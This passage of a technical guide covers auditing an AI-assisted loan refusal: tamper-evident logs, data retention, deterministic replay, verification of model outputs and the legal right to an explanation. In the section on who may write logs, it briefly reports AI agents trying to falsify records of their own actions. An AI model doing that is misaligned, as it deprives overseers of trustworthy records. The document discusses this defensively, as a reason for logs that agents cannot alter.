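If the forger edits only the text of 7041-C, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets e85a where the log has 41d7. Replacing that hash as well moves the mismatch to 7041-D, whose hash depends on it. But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash to the end, making the chain consistent again. The forger can also cut entries off the end, because the chain is still valid without 7041-D. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the last hash, b603, that the forger can't alter.

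*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes an early design for keeping logs on a machine that an attacker might take over. The attacker can't read entries made before the takeover, and can't alter or destroy them without detection. A log can do this by using a new secret key for each entry. After writing an entry, the machine derives the next key from the current one with a one-way function, then erases the current one. An attacker who arrives at entry 500 finds only the latest key and can't work backwards to forge entry 499. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, so it can recalculate the others and check the log.

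Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the public can't verify logs protected by shared secret keys of this kind. An auditor would need the secret to check the log, and could then also forge entries. Digital signatures avoid this problem, because the lender signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

### Merkle trees

Proving that a hash chain contains a particular record is awkward, because the auditor would have to recalculate every hash from that record to the end. This requires all the later records in full, including other applicants' data.

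A Merkle tree solves this. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until a single hash, the root, is left. For the four records of the refused loan:

root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

Here a, b, c and d are the hashes of 7041-A to 7041-D. To prove that 7041-C is in the tree, the lender gives the auditor the record itself, the hash d, and the combined hash H(a ‖ b). The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and checks that the answer matches the root. The auditor never sees the other three records.

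Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. If the lender makes four records for each of its 50,000 daily decisions, it will reach a million records in five days.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, argue that an untrusted logger should have to prove both that individual events are still in the log and that the log today is consistent with the log as others saw it earlier. The consistency proof compares two roots to show, for example, that Tuesday's tree contains all of Monday's records, unchanged and in the same order. Both proofs grow only with the number of levels in the tree. In benchmarks, their design handled more than 1,750 new events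 or 8,000 audits per second.

### Copies of the root held by outsiders

The lender should sign each root together with the time and the number of records. The signature shows who issued the root, but it doesn't stop the lender from rewriting its log and signing a new root. The lender could also show one root to its auditor and a different one to a regulator.

To rule this out, the lender has to send each signed root to someone it doesn't control, such as an external auditor or a timestamping service. If the regulator and the auditor compare their copies, they will also notice if the lender gave them different versions. A root is only 32 bytes long, so a year of hourly roots takes up about 280 KB, plus the signatures. An outsider can't recover any applicant's data from the roots.

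The timing of the roots matters more than their cost. The officer confirmed the refusal at 15:26. If the lender sends out a root only at midnight, a forger has more than eight hours to change the record before then, compared with 34 minutes if the lender sends out roots hourly.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, adds another check. The log issues signed timestamps, and Laurie explains that anyone who has seen one can later demand proof that the log includes the entry. Failure to supply that proof is evidence against the log. A lender could do the same by putting a signed receipt in each refusal letter. Very few applicants would use their receipts, but someone forging records wouldn't know which entries would be checked.

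### What "recorded" should mean

A receipt is misleading if the record can still disappear. When software saves a record, the operating system often keeps it in memory briefly before writing it to disk. If the power fails before the write, the record is lost, even though the software has already reported success.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a prototype that checks a request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt identifies the request and the record, gives the record's sequence number, and shows whether the record is durable. The prototype marks a record as durable only after it has added the complete record to the log and the operating system has confirmed that the data is on disk. It also has a faster mode that doesn't wait for this confirmation, and the receipt then marks the record as not durable.

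If the prototype can't write a record, it stops instead of continuing with a gap in the sequence. If a caller repeats a request because the first answer got lost, the prototype returns the original decision without adding a second record to the log. After a crash, it discards an incomplete final record, but it won't open a log if any complete record is damaged.

Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

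| What the system does before it answers | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the policy decision, with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Also signs and saves a record, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Also waits until the record is on disk | 16 ms | About 242 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. Extra threads didn't help, because the records have to enter a single sequence one at a time. With eight threads, each request waited longer, about 32 ms.

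This matters little to the lender. It makes nearly two decisions per second, which produce about seven records, and nobody would notice 16 ms in a process where an officer takes 41 seconds. A payment network with thousands of transactions per second couldn't use the design unchanged. It could write records to disk in batches and hold back each receipt until its batch was written, or split the work among several logs.

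The measurements come from one computer running a simple text-matching policy with no network, so they are a rough guide to what a real system would need. They are more credible than the figures they replace, because the released software did not reproduce the performance that Beshane's previous paper reported for a design that logged in the background.

A durable record can still be lost if the disk fails or an administrator restores an older copy of the whole log. The lender therefore needs a second copy on separate equipment, as well as the roots held by outsiders.

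### What tamper evidence can't prove

These methods protect a record only once it is in the log, so they can't prove that every event was logged. If the review screen had never sent 7041-C, the chain would run from 7041-B to 7041-D and pass every check. An auditor would discover the missing confirmation only by comparing the log with the loan management system.

Tamper evidence also can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The recorded income of €2,400 is wrong, and a hash chain would preserve the mistake. Beshane notes that the prototype doesn't authenticate the model name, user name or time that a caller supplies. If a colleague had borrowed officer 118's login, the log would name officer 118 as the user, and the hash chain would preserve that error too.

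If someone takes control of the logging software, later entries can't be trusted. Crosby and Wallach guarantee only the events logged before the takeover, and warn that nobody but the attacker knows when it happened.

The lender should therefore make sure that no system can write to or erase its own record. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, AI agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. If a loan agent searches a credit register, the record should come from the register's server or from a gateway between the agent and the register, because these receive the actual request whatever the agent later reports. A separate logging service should add the time and sequence number, and the agent's credentials should give it no access to the log. Only the agent can produce its written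 reasoning, but the software that runs the model can capture it as it appears.

The same rule should apply to people. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the few staff who may review customers' flagged conversations can't suppress or change the log of their own access. The lender's officers should likewise be unable to edit the record of their confirmations, and the engineers who maintain the loan system shouldn't administer its log. A small lender that doesn't have enough engineers to separate these jobs depends even more on the outsiders who hold its roots.

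### How long to keep the records

In deciding how long to keep its decision records, the lender has to consider limitation periods, the time people have to bring a legal claim, as well as the EU AI Act's minimums of six months for logs and ten years for technical documentation. In Germany, for example, an ordinary claim generally expires three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned the relevant facts. If the loan applicant discovers the misread income in July 2026, the claim would expire at the end of 2029. If the lender kept its logs for only six months, neither side would have them as evidence for most of that time.

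The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than it needs for its purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data the organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The lender could therefore refuse a request to erase the loan record during the six-month minimum retention period. After that, it would need a specific reason to keep the record, beyond the possibility that it might be useful one day.

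Bank statements are the hardest part of the file to justify keeping, because they can reveal a person's medical treatment, religion or union membership, none of which the lender needs. It is still safer to keep the full statements under tight access controls for as long as a claim is realistic, and then delete them completely. If the lender had kept only the lines that the language model used to work out the income, it would have deleted the proof of its mistake in this case, because the model used the €2,400 salary and ignored the €1,000 one.

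A retention schedule for the refused loan might look like this, assuming the German rule applies:

| Record | Keep until | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statements, full prompts and the copy of the officer's screen | End of 2029 | They are the only way to check the income and what the officer saw |
| Extracted income, estimate, versions, officer's action and letter | End of 2029 | They establish what the lender decided and how |
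| Scoring model 4.2 and bundle 32 | The limitation period ends for the last decision made with them | The lender needs them to run the decision again |
| Response times and other performance data | A few weeks after the decision | They rarely matter in a dispute |
| Hashes and signed roots | The lender deletes the last record that depends on them | An auditor needs them to check the remaining records |

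The end of 2029 is only a planning date, because an applicant who learned of the mistake in 2028 would have until the end of 2031. The decision is the lender's, but that possibility probably doesn't justify keeping thousands of other people's statements for two more years.

### Erasing data without breaking the log

If the lender deleted the applicant's income from an entry in a hash chain, every later hash would stop matching. It can avoid this by keeping personal data out of the chain from the start:

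1. The software stores the statements, the prompt and the income in an ordinary database.
2. It generates a long random value for the record, hashes the data together with that value, and puts only the hash in the chain.
3. When the time comes to erase the data, the lender deletes both the data and the random value from the database.
4. The hash stays where it is, so the rest of the chain still passes every check.

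The random value matters because a hash doesn't hide data that someone can guess, as Beshane warns. Without the random value, an employee with a laptop could hash every whole number of euros from 0 to 10,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. The chain also shouldn't contain names, and the lender has to delete any list that connects application 7041 to a person.

Backups are more difficult, because the lender may have copies of its database that it can't edit. It can encrypt each application's data with a separate key, then destroy the key to make the data unreadable in every copy. Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues used the same idea in *Vanish* to protect old data that third parties hold, such as archived emails. Their system scatters pieces of the key across many computers that discard them after a time, so the data becomes unreadable even if its owner doesn't know where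 all the copies are.

Destroying an encryption key makes the data unreadable only if no copy of the key survives, including in the lender's backups, and nobody has saved the decrypted data elsewhere. Even then, someone might break the encryption one day. A regulator could also reasonably object that unreadable data hasn't been erased, so the lender should delete the data itself wherever it can and rely on destroying the key for the copies it can't reach.

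Either method destroys some evidence. After the erasure, an auditor can still confirm that a record existed and that nobody has replaced its hash, but can't tell whether the income was €2,400. A legitimate erasure also looks much like a cover-up, so the lender should record in the log who erased the data, when and on what grounds. It also shouldn't let staff authorise the erasure of records about their own decisions.

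### When a court stops the deletion

A lawsuit can override a retention schedule. After The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, a US court ordered the company in May 2025 to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The logs included chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days.

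The news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be the most likely to delete their chats or make them temporary (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats*). If so, ordinary deletion would remove the most relevant evidence first and leave a biased sample. The court took this concern seriously. It thought it was too early to judge whether the burden of preserving the data was proportionate, and ordered OpenAI to continue until the court had more information (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*).

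In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand an overreach, arguing that the plaintiffs were speculating about what they might find and that keeping everything indefinitely broke its promises to users. The order covered OpenAI's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who built products on its models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI had never stored.

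A court can't assess evidence that no longer exists, but most of the people whose chats OpenAI kept had nothing to do with the dispute. In October 2025 the two sides agreed to a compromise, which the court approved. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended as of 26 September. It had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI says the stored data is from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can access it.

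The lender should be able to suspend deletion more selectively. When the applicant complains in July, the lender should immediately put a hold on the records for application 7041. Once it suspects template 12, it should extend the hold to every refusal made with that template and continue deleting other records on schedule.

### What the model's provider keeps

The lender may also hope to get evidence from the company that runs the language model. In 2026 the two largest US developers took different positions on how much data their business customers should have to let them keep.

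Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, even if those customers previously had zero data retention. Its main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. A spy or an extortionist can divide the work into steps that each look harmless, and a system that checks each request and immediately discards it can't connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions criminals who use stolen customer credentials, and argues that a human reviewer can still help to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors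 did not follow.

OpenAI agreed that single requests don't reveal enough, but proposed monitoring requests without keeping readable copies itself. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the content on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the keys. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI argues that many organisations can't hand over health or financial records without breaking their own obligations. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and legally required reports.

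Some information is still kept under a provider's zero-retention policy, but only the customer has a readable record. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something, and that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. This works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer wants to find the culprit, but less well when the culprit is the customer, who controls the record. Anthropic's original rule is stronger in that case, but it requires every honest customer to trust Anthropic with its data.

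The two positions have since moved closer together. In September, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that the system had entered public beta and that its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. Thirty-day retention is still the default for the covered models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, although eligible customers can temporarily use some of them with zero retention.

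Neither policy would help the lender much with the refused loan. With 30-day retention, the provider would normally have deleted the request of 3 March by 2 April, three months before the complaint. With zero retention, the provider would have stored no prompt or answer for the lender to look up with the response identifier in its record.

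## Running a past decision again

The provider's copy has been deleted, so the lender has only its own records. If it stored the full prompts, the settings and the version of each component, it can try to run the decision of 3 March again. To rerun the scoring model, the lender loads version 4.2 and enters an income of €2,400 with the applicant's other data, and it should get 9.0%. The language model is harder to rerun because it can return two different incomes from the same statements, even if nobody has changed it.

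### Why the same input can give a different output

One cause is the random choice of tokens. Most modern serving software adds a random number to the score that the model gives each token and takes the highest total, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. It picks the token *i* with the largest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number. A seed fixes the whole series of random numbers, so the same scores and the same seed always lead to the same token. At a temperature of zero the random part disappears, and the software takes the token with the highest score.

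The lender reads bank statements at temperature 0, so the answer should never vary. In practice it can, because the scores themselves vary slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, which means that the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

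1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

In the first line, rounding wipes out each 4 in turn. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough to survive.

The order of additions can depend on how busy the server is, because servers process several requests in one batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processing units and must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, the chip splits the work between the units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each unit handles whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right. If the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the chip rounds each sum to three significant digits, the first method gives 1,010 and the second gives 1,000.

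Real rounding differences are far smaller than this and usually don't matter. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different text, and the two answers can become increasingly different.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

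Thinking Machines Lab argues that such differences come from changes in batch size, which a customer can neither see nor control. Engineers often blame parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab says a language model's calculation normally doesn't depend on which processor finishes first. When its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, they got the same result every time.

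An income is only a few tokens long, so the lender's reading step is probably much more repeatable than generating a 1,000-token essay. It would be less repeatable if the model wrote a long chain of thought first, because an early difference in that reasoning could lead to a different income figure.

### Making outputs repeatable

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, which engineers call batch-invariant computation. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers were identical. This method is slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, answering 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after the researchers improved one component.

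SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, now offer a repeatable mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode, which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode also works at temperatures above zero because each request can carry its own seed. The vLLM project's *Batch Invariance* still describes vLLM's mode as beta and lists the models on which the developers have tested it.

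That list is worth checking. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that these modes produce, bit by bit, under different server conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, which is on vLLM's list, vLLM passed every comparison and SGLang passed with one of its two configurations. With Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on the list, both programs had mismatches in every category of test, including when the server split a long prompt into chunks or reused work from an earlier request. A mismatch in scores doesn't necessarily change the text. Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program, with a formal proof that its outputs don't depend on these conditions, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

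Making inference repeatable still slows it down. *LLM-42* (2026), which presents a system for repeatable inference, found that when one repeatable request joins ten ordinary ones, the server has to use the slower method for all of them and its output falls by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why companies mostly limit repeatable inference to debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%. Their alternative method processes each new prompt on its own and then pads every batch to the same size, which made it 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant approach. It guarantees repeatability only if the hardware, software versions, number format and division of work between chips stay the same, so the lender would have to record those as well.

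A repeatable mode also has to be on when the system makes the original decision. If the server read the statements in its ordinary mode in March, repeatable replays in July would all return the same income, but it might differ from the March figure. Only the company that runs the servers can turn the mode on, so to be sure of exact replays of its language-model steps, the lender would need a provider that offers them or an open-weight model on its own servers.

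### What a replay proves in a dispute

In an exact replay, the recorded inputs, versions and seed reproduce the recorded output character for character. A match on a longer output is stronger evidence that the recorded model and seed are correct. Many models would return an income of €2,400 from the same prompt, so matching that figure is weak evidence of which model was running. Matching a whole letter written at temperature 0.7 would be very hard with the wrong model or seed. If both runs used a repeatable mode and the outputs still differ, the record is wrong or incomplete.

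When a loan agent's decision depended on outside information, such as a credit register, the replay software should intercept each tool call and return the stored result. It should also supply the stored passages instead of running a new document search. This also prevents the replay from causing new effects, such as a second credit search on the applicant's file or, with a trading agent, another purchase of shares. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the record, the software should stop and report the difference instead of querying the live register.

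Replaying a decision with stored results helps show whether the fault lay in the information or in how the system used it. The replay can't prove that the register returned what the record contains.

When exact replay isn't possible, the lender can run the step many times and report the distribution of the outputs. If €2,400 comes back in 98 runs out of 100, the system normally makes this mistake with these statements, and it has probably affected other applicants. If €2,400 comes back in only two, this applicant was unlucky. The lender still made a mistake, but it is less likely to find hundreds of similar cases.

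If none of the runs returns €2,400, the record could still be genuine. An output that occurs 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The lender should also spread the runs over several days and times of day, because the batch size depends on the load.

The refusal letter needs a statistical replay too, since the language model wrote it at temperature 0.7 and the lender stored no seed. The lender could generate 100 new letters and count how many give "short employment history" as the reason. A high count would show that the model reliably writes this reason, but not that it is the true reason for the refusal. To test that, the lender would have to change facts about the applicant and see whether the decision changes.

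### When the model has been retired

If the provider has shut down the language model, nobody outside the provider can replay the reading step. The lender could send the statements to the model's successor, but the result would mainly show how the successor reads them. The lender can still replay the parts it holds, including the PDF conversion, the scoring model and the cut-off rule. This would confirm that an income of €2,400 led to a refusal, but not show why the income was recorded as €2,400.

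The lender can partly substitute its other records for a replay. It can find two-job applicants from February, when template 11 was in use, and from March, when template 12 was in use, and compare each recorded income with the statements. If the February incomes are mostly totals and the March incomes are mostly the larger salary, the new template is the likely cause. The recorded incomes came from the real system at the time, so in one respect they are better evidence than a replay in July. However, the February and March applicants are different people, and the provider might have changed something on its side in the same week as the template change.

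Open-weight models don't disappear in the same way. Anyone who has kept a copy with the right hash can run it if they have suitable software and hardware.

### Checking that the declared model produced the output

Comparing a service's answers with an earlier reference can reveal that the model was replaced, but it doesn't show which model produced a particular answer. Other methods check the computation that produced the answers.

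The methods that need the least computation rely on fingerprints of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider store the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, in 258 bytes. A checker who has the model's weights can later run the prompt and answer through the model in one pass and compare the activations, allowing for small rounding differences. For a model with 13 billion parameters, creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and the check took 81 milliseconds. In the main tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, including an added instruction to praise tacos.

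The fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the answer. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model and then run the expensive model over the finished text to get valid activations. Ong and colleagues expect small edits to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, closes the first gap by checking the choice of tokens. The provider and the checker use the same seed, and the checker calculates what it would have chosen at each position. Its score for a token is the difference between the highest total and the total of the token that the provider actually returned:

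δ = (highest value of ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (value for the returned token)

If both chose the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time with an honest provider, δ is zero. Rounding differences usually give small values, while a different model gives larger or more frequent nonzero values. The method adds no work for the provider. It could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original within 300 tokens, but subtler changes needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

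At temperature zero the checker doesn't need the seed, so the method suits the lender's reading step. But if each income takes five tokens, 300 tokens would cover 60 applications. The checker could conclude that the provider had probably used the right model for the group as a whole, but couldn't tell whether it had done so for this applicant. A dishonest provider could also behave honestly only at temperature zero. TOPLOC and Token-DiFR both require the weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use either. The provider would have to run the check itself or give an auditor access to the weights.

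Trusted hardware works with closed models. The program runs in a protected part of the processor that the server's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which software is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. That software can then hash the weights and sign each answer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that running models in protected hardware reduced output by 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard settings in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

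The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. This means trusting its keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Somebody also has to inspect the software, because a valid signature on a faulty program proves only that the faulty program ran.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that it can't later match to different weights. For each answer, the provider writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them all for that prompt and answer. The proof doesn't reveal the weights. Checking it takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the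 zkLLM system took almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, which is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of better hardware. A proof for a 2,000-token prompt would then take roughly 31 to 48 seconds. That is practical for a disputed loan, but proving all of the lender's 50,000 daily applications would occupy about 18 to 28 processors around the clock. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, but FlashProve does. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the prompt. The fastest rate that Xia and colleagues list, 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, comes from a vendor's blog.

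Many of these proofs cover a slightly different model from the one customers use. Song points out that they replace the model's floating-point numbers with whole numbers, which are easier to prove things about. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two versions can produce different tokens, and an honest provider then can't prove its answer. Song's system instead checks random samples of the real calculation. It needed 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass, though the system would still catch a provider that used a cheaper model for the whole answer. The proof shows that the provider holds a valid calculation leading to the answer, but not which computer ran it or when.

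*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The provider puts the model's activations into a Merkle tree, and the checker recalculates a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This can detect that the provider ran a substantially different model, but it doesn't establish that every step was correct, and it reveals some of the model's internal values.

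For a closed model, trusted hardware is the most practical choice at present because it adds little overhead. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense for the occasional decision important enough to justify the wait.

### Replaying the income reading

Suppose the language model that read the applicant's statements is still available in July. The lender takes the stored text of the statements, so that it doesn't have to convert the PDFs again, and sends it to the same snapshot at temperature 0. It makes 100 calls with template 11 and 100 with template 12. It alternates between them, so that a busy server or an unannounced change at the provider would affect both equally. Everything else in the two configuration bundles is identical. The results are invented:

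| Income returned | Template 11 ("total regular income from all sources") | Template 12 ("monthly salary") |
|---|---|---|
| €3,400 | 97 | 0 |
| €2,400 | 3 | 100 |

The difference is too large to plausibly be chance, so the lender can conclude that the new wording causes the mistake with these statements and that the refusal wasn't a one-off error by the rented model. The three wrong answers under template 11 suggest that the model occasionally misread people with two jobs under the old template too, so the lender should also search the months before March for affected applicants.

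The replay used the provider's servers as they were in July. The recorded incomes from February and March can help confirm that the model behaved the same way in those months.

None of the methods for verifying the model would have helped this applicant. Even a flawless zero-knowledge proof from the provider on 3 March would have confirmed only that the declared model received template 12 and returned €2,400.

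## Giving reasons for a scoring model's decision

The replay would show the lender how €2,400 got into the file, but the applicant has only a letter that gives "short employment history" as the reason for the refusal. To judge that letter, an investigator has to know what explanation the applicant is legally entitled to and what actually raised the estimate to 9.0%.

### What the lender owes the applicant

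The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she couldn't afford €10 a month. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

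In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives a person scored by an automated system a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the real assessment differed from the one the firm described, the firm has to explain the real one.

The explanation must be clear enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, but a company must explain even a complex model. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted much more, including the formula, the value given to each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check whether the explanation was true.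 The Court didn't require this, and noted that people can check the accuracy of their data through a separate right to see it.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the information was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved.

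For the loan applicant, the right to see the data is at least as valuable as the right to an explanation, because a copy of the data would show an income of €2,400. One obstacle to the right to an explanation is that it covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a loan officer confirmed this refusal. But the Court had already held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The lender would also struggle to show that an officer who spent 41 seconds on the file and opened no bank statements made a real decision.

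Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a human was involved, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It took effect in August 2026, too late for a refusal in March and a complaint in July.

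In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, so that it would permit them on certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the change, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped it. Negotiations were still under way in April 2026, when the Council of the EU explained a second compromise text. The proposed changes to Article 12 could matter more to the loan applicant because, according to the campaign group Liberties, they would make it harder for people to obtain the data that companies hold about them.

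US law is older and more specific. Since 1976, lenders have had to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, says that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone because of a score may name only factors in that score, and must name every factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so it could give "income" as a reason without stating the figure of €2,400. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

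The duty to give reasons survived two recent changes. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew circulars stating that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the underlying rule stayed the same. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. That rule left the duty in place. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change cripples the agency's enforcement of fair lending. Lenders still can't treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and a true statement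 of reasons helps to expose those that do.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will go further than the federal rule by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data would probably have helped the loan applicant more than any list of reasons, since anyone who earns €3,400 a month would notice that their income was recorded as €2,400.

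### Dividing the estimate among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. This takes only a few lines of arithmetic for the lender's scoring model, which adds up the effects of its three inputs in log-odds and then converts the total into a probability. For an applicant with average figures, the total is −2.94, or a 5% chance of default. The table shows how far each input moves the total for the applicant in this case.

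| Input | Figure the model used | Average | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €3,200 | −0.45 per €1,000 | +0.36 |
| Time in employment | 1 year | 5 years | −0.06 per year | +0.24 |
| Debt | €2,300 | €2,000 | +0.10 per €1,000 | +0.03 |
| Total | | | | +0.63 |

Adding 0.63 to −2.94 gives −2.31, which corresponds to a 9.0% chance of default. With the true income of €3,400, the share for income would have been −0.09 instead of +0.36. The estimate would then have been 5.9%, below the 8% cut-off, and the lender would have granted the loan.

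The letter therefore named only the second-largest factor and left out the largest, which rested on a misread figure. In one respect this is worse than an invented reason, because the applicant really had been employed for only a year, so the letter would have seemed right.

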